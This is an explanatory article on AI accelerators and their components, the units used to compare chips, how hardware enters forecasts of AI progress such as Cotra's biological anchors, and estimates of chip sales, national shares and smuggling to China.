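# Chips, supply chains and hardware-software co-design in AI forecasts

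## AI chips and the forecasts built on them

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors specialised for the large volumes of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors are the best-known examples. Google designs TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium chips. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's products supplied about two thirds of the computing capacity then in use.

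Models trained with more computing power have tended to perform better, so forecasters of AI progress treat computing power as a main input. Most have reduced the hardware to one number, the amount of computation that a given sum of money buys. A smaller body of work models what different chips can do, how fast factories can make them, and how chips and AI software shape each other. Whether this detail changes a forecast depends on what the single number leaves out, including the parts of the chip.

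### The parts of a chip

An AI model is, in practice, a very large set of numbers called parameters. Running the model mostly means multiplying those parameters by other numbers and adding up the results. The usual measure of a chip's speed is therefore FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (single multiplications or additions) it can perform per second. FLOP without the "/s" refers to the number of operations.

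The processor, a piece of silicon called the logic die, does this arithmetic. Nvidia's processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developed from chips for drawing images and can still run many kinds of parallel calculation. Google's TPU is more specialized because it is designed around the operations that neural networks use most.

A processor can hold only a small part of a large model at any moment. The rest is stored beside it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed the processor at high speed. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between the memory and the processor. When data arrive too slowly, the arithmetic units sit idle, whatever their rated FLOP/s. Designers have responded by adding memory, and Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than double the 141 on the earlier H200. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip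 Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that HBM's share of component costs across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips rose from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two thirds by the end of 2025.

Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one unit. CoWoS, the version made by the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, places the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into such a small space.

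Accelerators also need links to other chips, because the largest models do not fit on one. Many chips split the work and pass partial results to each other, within a server and across a building. Much of the equipment that links them is separate from the chips and missing from the usual chip statistics. Epoch AI excludes network switches, ordinary host processors, cooling, power delivery and buildings from its component costs, so its estimate of roughly $53 billion for the four designers in 2025 is far below the full price of working data centres.

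### From a design to an answer

Nvidia's part, the design, comes first. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes how engineers set the requirements, turn them into an abstract model of the circuit, and use specialised software to translate that model into a physical layout. They design for one particular manufacturing process, using a kit of specifications from the factory. A leading-edge design takes a year or longer.

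Nvidia sends the chip's layout to TSMC, which fabricates nearly all of the world's leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC starts with a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 millimetres across. Its machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. Hundreds of such steps build up the transistors and then the metal wiring above them. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The finished wafer is cut into individual dies. Some have defects, and the share that work (the yield) determines how many chips TSMC gets from each wafer.

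SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. They stack memory dies, connect them vertically through the silicon, and ship the stacks to TSMC for packaging. For an Nvidia H100, TSMC places six stacks around the GPU, though two of the H100's three versions ship with only five enabled.

The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server and the server into a data-centre rack. Data-centre operators buy these chips in very large numbers. OpenAI, for example, planned a single cluster with the cloud company Oracle that would use 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

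To train a model, chips process enormous quantities of data, repeatedly comparing the model's outputs with the desired ones and adjusting its parameters, for weeks or months. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, and reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 of the newer A100s.

Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A user's question goes to a group of chips that already hold the model's parameters in memory. The chips read the parameters, do the multiplications and produce a small piece of text, then repeat the process until the answer is complete. Developers once treated inference mainly as a running cost, but it has since become a source of capability too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes particularly large recent gains in mathematics, software engineering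 and science to models that use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer.

### The forecasting identity

A forecaster who wants to skip all of this can write one line:

**effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency**

Spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar gives physical compute, the number of operations a developer can afford. Software efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given number of operations, and its growth is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute combines the two by counting the operations that a base year's software would need to reach the same capability. If a new training method reaches last year's performance with half the operations, the same machines provide twice as much effective compute.

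The following example of the identity uses invented but realistic figures. An accelerator costs $30,000, has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and runs for four years, or about 126 million seconds. If the software uses a third of its arithmetic capacity, the chip completes about 4 × 10²² operations, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ per dollar. Including electricity and buildings would lower that figure. A developer with $10 million for a training run can afford 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, the developer doubles the budget, a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations, and better algorithms need a third as many operations for the same result. Physical compute has grown 2.6-fold, to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and effective compute, which includes the algorithmic improvement, has grown 7.8-fold, to about 1.1 × 10²⁶. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, better algorithms account for a little over half of the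 growth in effective compute, higher spending for about a third, and cheaper hardware for about an eighth.

Recent papers use similar growth rates. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. They warn that the uncertainties multiply along with the factors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how governments could check compliance with an AI treaty, uses a lower rate of 1.3 for hardware and the same rate of 3 for algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites nearly the same two rates for inference, as the components of the fall in the price of reaching a fixed score on science, mathematics and programming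 tests.

The disagreement over algorithms matters far more than the one over hardware. Over ten years, the gap between hardware estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 a year compounds to a factor of about four. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates for algorithms that run from 3 to 6 a year, a gap that compounds to a factor of about a thousand over the same period. Effective compute is also a rough measure. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses it but calls it a simplification that neglects many important features of algorithmic progress.

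### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated the most influential forecast of this kind in September 2020 with the post *Draft report on AI timelines*. It forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster. Cotra's proxy for that arrival was the year when someone could afford the computation to train a single model capable of causing that change.

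Writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky used an earlier version of this approach in the 1990s, as Cotra recounted in an interview with Filan (2021). They estimated the computing power of the human brain, extrapolated the falling price of computers, and expected human-level AI roughly when a computer that powerful would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Cotra thought this left out most of the cost, because a computer that could run a brain is of little use without the right program, and training is the search for that program.

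The forecast therefore has two parts. The first estimates how many operations the training would take with 2020 software, using six biological comparisons, or anchors. The smallest is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest is all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors over evolutionary history. Together the anchors give a range of about 22 orders of magnitude. The second part uses the identity to estimate how much effective compute a developer could afford in each year. The probability that training is affordable in a given year is the share of the range below that year's effective compute.

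This second half uses two curves for hardware and one for software. The price of computation halves every two and a half years and levels off around 2100, after a millionfold improvement. Spending on the largest training run rises from about $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it approaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a ceiling that Cotra set by comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Software progress halves the required computation every two to three years.

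Cotra did look behind the price curve. *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), a series of posts on hardware and AI timelines, sets out how she thought a 144-fold improvement in FLOP per dollar could come about over some 20 years:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chip designs suited to deep learning, with less precise arithmetic and better links between chips | 6 |
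| Research costs spread over longer product lives | 2 |
| Lower sale prices once improvement slows | 2 |
| Larger-scale, more specialised production | 2 |

Multiplied together, these imply a doubling about every 2.8 years, a little slower than the curve in the model. Memory isn't listed separately, the links between chips are grouped with arithmetic precision, and the model has no term for the number of chips that factories can produce. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra called the hardware forecast probably the least informed piece of her model. In the post itself, she described the estimates as "very much in flux".

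Spending little effort on the hardware forecast was still defensible, because a threefold error in hardware hardly matters when the compute requirement is uncertain by 22 orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog retrospective from 2026, judges Cotra close on both spending and the price of compute. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, which the retrospective considers too late, mainly because software improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she had assumed.

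Errors in hardware estimates matter more in shorter-term forecasts. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, overestimating the hardware threefold makes the predicted date for reaching any given threshold about six months too early. A six-month error is negligible in a forecast for mid-century, but serious in a forecast for the next two years or in an estimate of how far one country's developers trail another's.

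### Where the identity can mislead

**Chips with the same FLOP/s can do different amounts of work.** The identity counts arithmetic, and so do H100-equivalents, the unit analysts often use to add up different chips. But a chip with twice the memory bandwidth of another and the same FLOP/s may write text for a single user almost twice as fast, because reading the model's parameters from memory takes longer than multiplying them. The effect also shows in industry totals. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of the group's findings, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

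**Chip supply may not rise with spending.** Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar assumes that chip prices stay the same as spending increases. This is reasonable for one buyer among many, since a developer that doubles its budget can buy chips that would have gone to someone else, but not for the industry as a whole. If factories can make a million accelerators this year and every buyer's budget doubles, buyers will probably get the same million accelerators at a higher price. Chip production can grow only as fast as the supply of its scarcest input, which was memory in 2026, and new capacity takes time to build.

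**Software gains may depend on the chip.** Software efficiency can be hard to separate from hardware, though the identity treats it as a separate factor, worth the same on any machine. For example, AI developers found ways to train and run models with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and chip designers built processors that handle such numbers faster. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput, so going from 32 bits to 8 roughly quadruples it, but only for a developer with both the method and the chip. A forecaster could enter that gain under hardware or under software, and could easily count it twice. Available chips also steer research towards the methods that suit them, an effect known as the hardware lottery. The number of chips can matter too. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the computing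 power that developers devote to experiments sets the pace of algorithmic progress, so a chip shortage would slow two of the identity's factors at once.

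## Choosing a unit for AI computing power

To add up different chips, a forecaster has to convert them into a common unit. Each unit measures only one property of a chip, so two chips can be equal in one unit and differ several-fold in another. Nvidia's H100, H200 and H20, all from the Hopper generation, show how large these differences can be. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The H20 does arithmetic much more slowly than the H100 because Nvidia designed it to comply with American limits on exports to China.

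| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 |
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| H100-equivalents | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 141 | 96 |
| Rated power (watts) | 700 | 700 | 400 |

Nvidia publishes the speeds, bandwidths and memory sizes. The H100-equivalents and power ratings come from Epoch AI's data on chip production.

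### Counting arithmetic or electricity

FLOP/s is the natural unit for training, which consists mostly of arithmetic. But a FLOP/s figure means little without the precision of the numbers involved. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit ones. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, but few large models use this feature. A comparison that mixes these figures can therefore be wrong by a factor of four, even between identical chips.

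Total processing performance, the unit in American export rules, adjusts for precision by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores about 15,800 at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision. The unit measures only arithmetic, but it suits regulators, who need a number that manufacturers cannot change by quoting a different precision.

H100-equivalents are easier to picture, and they correct for a growing difference between old and new chips. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. A count of chips would have missed much of the increase. But the unit ignores bandwidth and memory, so the H200 counts as exactly one H100 in the table despite having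 43% more bandwidth and 76% more memory.

Gigawatts measure the electricity that chips or data centres can draw. They are useful for planning power grids, and outsiders can often estimate them from construction permits and satellite images when the chips inside are unknown. However, the computing power in a gigawatt changes with each chip generation. By Epoch AI's figures, the H100 does about 1.8 times as much arithmetic per watt as its predecessor, the A100, which provides 0.32 H100-equivalents for 400 watts. A forecast in gigawatts omits that improvement. Analysts also need to check whether a figure covers only the chips or the whole building, including cooling.

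### When memory sets the pace

For each token (a word or part of a word) that a model writes, the chip has to read the parameters from memory and do the arithmetic. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

**time per step = the larger of (operations ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth)**

Engineers call this the roofline model, after the shape of its graph. For example, an AI model might have 50 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), and use all of them for every token. Producing one token then requires 100 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. It also requires reading all 50 gigabytes of parameters from memory. On an H100, the arithmetic takes 0.05 milliseconds and the reading takes 14.9, so when the chip generates one token at a time, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

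Operators reduce the waste by batching, which means handling many requests in the same step. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them for every request in the batch, so the arithmetic grows with the batch while the reading stays the same. Arithmetic becomes the limit when the two times are equal:

**batch size at the crossover = bytes per parameter × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × bandwidth)**

The size of the model cancels out, and the crossover depends only on the chip and the precision.

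| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read the parameters (milliseconds) | 14.9 | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| Arithmetic per request (milliseconds) | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.338 |
| Tokens per second for a single request | 67 | 96 | 80 |
| Batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit | 295 | 206 | 37 |
| Maximum tokens per second, all requests | 19,800 | 19,800 | 2,960 |

Measured in FLOP/s, the H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, yet it is about 20% faster for a single user. It keeps up with the H100 until the batch reaches about 44 requests. With several hundred requests, the H100 produces nearly seven times as many tokens, which matches the ratio of their FLOP/s. FLOP/s is a reasonable unit for training and for "prefill", the stage of inference in which the model reads a long prompt all at once, because both process a very large number of tokens in each step, far beyond the crossover.

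Long conversations change the result again. The model keeps notes on everything it has read so far, called the key-value cache, and each request has its own. Batching doesn't help here, because every cache has to be read separately at each step. Suppose each request has a cache of 1 gigabyte, an invented but plausible size for a long task. An H100 has 30 gigabytes left after storing the parameters, enough for 30 requests, and needs 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory. That makes about 1,260 tokens per second. An H20 fits 46 requests and produces about 1,920 tokens per second, and an H200 fits 91 and produces about 3,100. (This leaves out the arithmetic on the caches, which is small in many model designs.)

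The same H20 is therefore worth from 0.15 to 1.5 H100s, depending on the work. These are upper limits, since real systems reach neither their peak FLOP/s nor their peak bandwidth. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, but processing a batch of different requests requires reading most of the parameters, which pushes the crossover higher. The links between chips can also limit performance.

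### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI published its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to capture these effects in a single score per chip. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* adds memory and communication between chips to the usual FLOP/s comparison.

The Index takes a fixed kind of work, agentic tasks with a long and growing context, and estimates how much of it each chip can do as part of a complete system. The estimate involves three quantities: concurrency, the number of requests per chip at one time; output speed, the number of tokens per second that each request receives; and throughput, the total number of tokens per second that the chip produces. An operator can usually raise throughput only by accepting a lower output speed. The Index expresses each chip's capacity relative to that of Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, which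 scores 1.

The Index's scores differ greatly from the ratios of FLOP/s. According to Nexithon Technologies' trade article *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the Index gives a GB300 roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100, though its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. An H100 therefore scores about 0.04. The Index also gives different scores to systems that use the same silicon. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack in which 72 GPUs share fast links, and the B300 HGX is a server with eight GPUs of the same generation. The rack has about 1.9 times the server's capacity per GPU, though the two are practically the same in H100-equivalents.

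A GB300 has about 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100 and 3.6 times the memory, and no figure on the specification sheet differs by anywhere near a factor of 25. But on a large model the advantages multiply. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Sixteen H100s can hold it with 30 gigabytes per chip to spare for caches, while a rack of 72 GB300s has about 277 to spare per chip, enough for each chip to handle nine times as many requests. The sixteen H100s also sit in two separate servers, so they must exchange results over slower connections, and they lack the GB300's circuits for 4-bit arithmetic.

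The performance ratio between two chips varies by AI model, because so much depends on whether the model fits in memory. In Nvidia's own tests on agentic coding tasks, the GB300 NVL72 had up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an eight-chip H200 server for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. For Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, it had up to 80 times the throughput. One likely reason is that Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, and the H200 server has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia has an incentive to publish its most flattering comparisons, but a fivefold difference between two models suggests that no single score should be used for all inference. The Index is also an estimate from a model of the hardware, and it doesn't apply to training, where the gap between generations is smaller. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera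 Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to twice the performance in training for Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, and a more than tenfold gain in throughput per watt for agentic inference.

### Why agentic capacity grew faster than computing power

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li, combines the Index with chip sales data and finds that the capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6× for agentic inference and 2.6× for 8-bit arithmetic in the year to mid-2026. Newer chips account for most of the difference between the two figures, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

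A hypothetical fleet with two kinds of chip shows how the gap can arise. Its owner starts with 100 H100s and 25 GB300s and adds 104 GB300s over the year. If a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, computing capacity rises from 162.5 to 422.5 H100 equivalents, or 2.6-fold. If it counts as 25 H100s, inference capacity rises from 725 to 3,325, or 4.6-fold. The growth rates differ because the H100s make up most of the starting total in the first count but only a small part of it in the second.

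This kind of gap closes as the old chips become a smaller part of the total. If the owner keeps buying GB300s so that computing capacity grows 2.6-fold every year, inference capacity grows about 3-fold in the second year and 2.7-fold in the third, for a total of 38-fold over three years. A forecaster who extrapolated the first year's 4.6-fold growth would expect 97-fold, and one who relied on FLOP/s would expect 18-fold. Both would be wrong by a factor of two or more. A new generation can open the gap again, as Vera Rubin may do, but these jumps depend on when chips are released, so they are a poor basis for a steady trend.

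### Throughput against speed per user

Measured benchmarks offer a check on modelled scores and show that a system's inference speed depends on its load. Nexithon Technologies reports that in November 2026, a Vera Rubin NVL72 serving 1,536 requests at once produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, the same class of system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. The busy system's total output was 61 times higher, but each user got text at a fifth of the speed. At the 90th percentile, users waited 9.2 seconds for the first token on the busy system, against 0.2 seconds with five requests.

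These results come from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It sends requests to a running system over a network, as a customer would, and varies how many arrive at once. MLCommons (2026) plots each system's throughput against speed per user. The plots use steps because a smooth line between two measured points could suggest performance nobody has achieved, for example where a system runs out of memory.

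SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, runs a rival benchmark called InferenceX, which repeats its tests whenever software or drivers change. Its older tests use prompts and answers of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) argue in *AgentX* that these tests no longer resemble real use, because agents with long contexts now dominate the traffic. Their replacement replays the structure of recorded coding sessions. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the text is synthetic, but the test preserves message lengths, the pauses between messages, which parts of the context can be reused, and when one agent starts several others. Reuse matters because more than 95% of the input in these sessions can come from existing caches, and a system that loses its caches has to process the same text again.

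The choice of test and operating point can change a comparison between chips by nearly a factor of ten. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* gives Vera Rubin up to 3.7 times the throughput of the GB300 NVL72 on MLPerf Inference, an older benchmark. On AgentX, the company claims up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user. The second figure also reflects better energy efficiency, but much of the difference probably comes from the demanding speed. Near its top speed per user, the older system can serve very few users at once, so almost any newer system will beat it by a large ratio.

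Results also depend on the equipment and software around the chip. Nvidia reports that software alone raised performance by up to 1.6 times between two rounds of MLPerf Inference. In a test described by Nexithon Technologies, the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius added shared flash storage for caches to a server with eight B300s. The server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour as with high-bandwidth memory alone. Both companies sell such systems, but the result is plausible because, without the storage, 60% of the server's prefill work went to text it had already processed.

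EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) presents a benchmark from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London that records cost, speed and accuracy for each configuration instead of ranking chips. It includes the time an agent spends waiting for tools that run on ordinary processors. The researchers find that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest. For a forecaster who needs one number, a workable compromise is to set a minimum speed and count only what the system delivers above it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this with agents per megawatt, the number of agents a system can run at once for each megawatt it draws while meeting targets for speed and delay.

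Another possible unit is tokens served, which measures output directly and which AI companies sometimes publish. However, a token from a large model takes far more computation than one from a small model, and the number of tokens in a task changes over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares several ways of measuring the decline in prices, using about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of using the same model fell by about 10% a year, or by about half after adjusting for the rising quality of models. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because the extra tokens used by reasoning models outweighed the lower price per token. Growth in tokens served can therefore overstate growth in useful work, but it can also understate it if better models do more with each token.

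### China's share in different units

The choice of unit can change a policy figure by more than a factor of two. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, gives China about 11% of the world's AI computing capacity in gigawatts but about 5% in H100-equivalents. The two shares describe the same chips and differ because Chinese hardware does less arithmetic per watt. They imply that China's chips need about 2.5 times as much power per H100-equivalent as those in the rest of the world.

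Europe 2031 acknowledges the problem but still uses gigawatts. It is written for policymakers who have to plan electricity supply, and it mainly compares Europe and the United States. Both use the same hardware, so the unit does not distort that comparison. But the forecast that China will reach about 15% by 2031 would mislead a reader who took it as a measure of China's ability to train advanced models.

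The H20 shows how much further the figures can diverge. By Epoch AI's central estimates, Nvidia shipped about 963,000 of them in 2024. The number of H100s that would match them depends on the property compared:

| Property | H100s needed to match 963,000 H20s |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 144,000 |
| Rated power | 550,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,150,000 |

The smallest figure is the right one for judging whether China can train a frontier model. The largest may be closer for estimating how many agents China could run. Even then, the 5% share isn't obviously too low, because the rest of the world has been buying Blackwell chips, which have a similar advantage. An H20 does about ten times as much inference per unit of arithmetic as an H100 on the roofline estimate for long tasks, and the Blackwell GB300 does too on Epoch AI's Index. The H20's smaller memory would put it at a disadvantage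 on the largest models.

The answer also depends on Huawei's Ascend chips, for which measured benchmarks are of little help. InferenceX covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, but none from Huawei. There is also no settled definition of a country's share. Europe 2031 drew its figures from Epoch AI's data on who owns the chips. Another Epoch AI dataset tracks where the chips end up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, use it to estimate that about 10% of the computing power delivered since 2022 is in China and 72% is in the United States.

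## Counting the chips that exist

No company or government publishes a count of the world's AI chips, so analysts infer one from financial reports, company statements and each other's estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is the most detailed open attempt, with data from 2022 for Nvidia and from 2024 for most other designers. By its count, the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A typical estimate for one chip in one quarter could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

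### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, but not how many chips it sold. Epoch AI estimates the number by splitting the revenue among products, based on what executives tell investors, and dividing each part by an estimated average price. It then converts the chips to H100-equivalents using their 8-bit speed.

The quarter from February to April 2025 is a convenient example because Nvidia disclosed more than usual. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s, about 13% of its compute sales, which implies a total of about $35 billion. Blackwell chips made up nearly 70%, and the rest came mostly from H100s and H200s. Epoch AI's central prices then give the following:

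| | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B200) | $24.5 billion | $37,000 | 662,000 | 1,670,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.9 billion | $25,600 | 230,000 | 230,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 404,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | $35 billion | | 1,296,000 | 1,960,000 |

Prices are the least certain input. Customers negotiate them privately, and some buy complete servers, whose other parts also count towards Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI's price range for Blackwell is $33,000 to $42,000. The quarter's total would be 2.21 million H100-equivalents if all three prices were at the bottom of their ranges and 1.72 million if all were at the top, an error of about 13% either way. The split between products matters less in this estimate, since moving five percentage points of revenue from Blackwell to the older H100s lowers the total by less than 3%.

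Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips as they are usually counted. The model had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. These errors partly cancel, so its total was about 7% too low in H100-equivalents.

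### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

This method doesn't work for Google, which has kept most of its TPUs for its own data centres and cloud customers. Epoch AI instead starts with the revenue of Broadcom, which turns Google's design into a physical chip, orders production from TSMC and sells the chips to Google. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 financial year. Custom accelerators brought in roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion, of which Google probably paid about $12 billion.

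Broadcom doesn't publish prices either. Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to produce, adding up the logic die, the memory, the packaging, and the circuit board and assembly. It then allows for Broadcom's profit:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

A TPU v6e costs about $1,750 to make, which implies a price of about $4,400 at a 60% margin. Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible, which would put the price between $3,500 and $5,000. The same revenue therefore implies 43% more chips at the lowest margin than at the highest.

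The mix of TPU versions matters even more. At Epoch AI's median prices, $12 billion buys 2.9 million v6e chips (2.7 million H100-equivalents), 2 million of the older v5p (0.9 million) or 1 million of the newer v7 (2.3 million). Google doesn't disclose the mix, so Epoch AI infers it from launch dates and conversations with industry experts.

Amazon's Trainium2 shows how far off an indirect estimate can be. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of these chips. Its best evidence was that two large sites built for Anthropic held about a million, and it had to guess what share of the total that was. In a dataset note that month, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that shipments exceeded 2 million. On February 5, Amazon reported 1.4 million. The 2.5 million estimate was 1.8 times the number Amazon reported, but the excess was less than 4% of the world's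 computing power.

For Huawei, Epoch AI mostly combines other analysts' work. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI settled on about 800,000, partly because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail. The database leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and various start-ups, which Epoch AI believes make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

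### Customs records and smuggling

Sales figures don't show which country a chip ends up in, so Epoch AI combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. The shares mentioned earlier, 72% for the United States and 10% for China, come from this method. China's share includes chips it makes itself.

Customs records need a lot of interpretation because they sort goods into broad categories. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the code for processors and controllers as a proxy for AI chips and reports $304 billion of world imports in 2023. Nvidia's entire data-centre revenue for roughly the same year was $47.5 billion, so most of that trade must have been in other chips. A chip may also cross one border on its way to a server factory and another inside the finished server, so adding up imports would count it twice.

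Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can reveal smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap fits other reports of smuggling through Malaysia, but it isn't proof. Trade records often disagree for ordinary reasons, and these records don't identify the chips inside the servers.

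Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total amount of smuggling in two ways:

- **Diversion.** American indictments and news investigations describe chips that left legal channels, together worth nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts doubtful allegations and then scales up for smuggling that nobody has detected. It assumes that about a quarter comes to light, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median result is 530,000.
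- **Resale.** Journalists have counted dozens of vendors selling banned chips inside China. Multiplying the number of vendors by a plausible volume for each, and allowing for buyers who import chips themselves, gives a median of 700,000.

The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The overlap between the two methods is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are very wide and some cases appear in both sets of evidence. An earlier estimate of 452,000 from the policy newsletter ChinaTalk is also within the interval, but it isn't independent either, since ChinaTalk and Epoch AI drew on the same think-tank model of the resale market.

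Smuggling hardly affects the world total, because Nvidia's revenue already includes the smuggled chips, but it matters for China's share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips raises the share to almost 9% (with a confidence interval of about 7% to 13%), close to the 10% from customs data. These figures all exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

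### Data centres, owners and users

Large data centres are hard to hide. Satellite images and permits reveal a site's power capacity, which analysts can use to work out how many chips it could run. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, used this kind of evidence to show that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment but not the chips inside, so the analyst has to know or assume the chip model. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, was 500,000 to 1 million Trainium2 chips, even though Epoch could also use statements from Amazon.

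Site data are also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assembled an earlier dataset of 500 systems from public sources in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, but it captured only 10–20%. Chinese sites are especially easy to miss. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds when they charted Epoch AI's data by country. Site data can therefore provide a minimum for a company's total, but scaling them up to a full count can produce large errors, as it did for Trainium2.

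Epoch AI also estimates who owns the chips and who uses them. To estimate ownership, it divides total sales among buyers based on their capital spending, company filings and analysts' estimates. By its estimate, Google owned the most at the end of 2025, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total.

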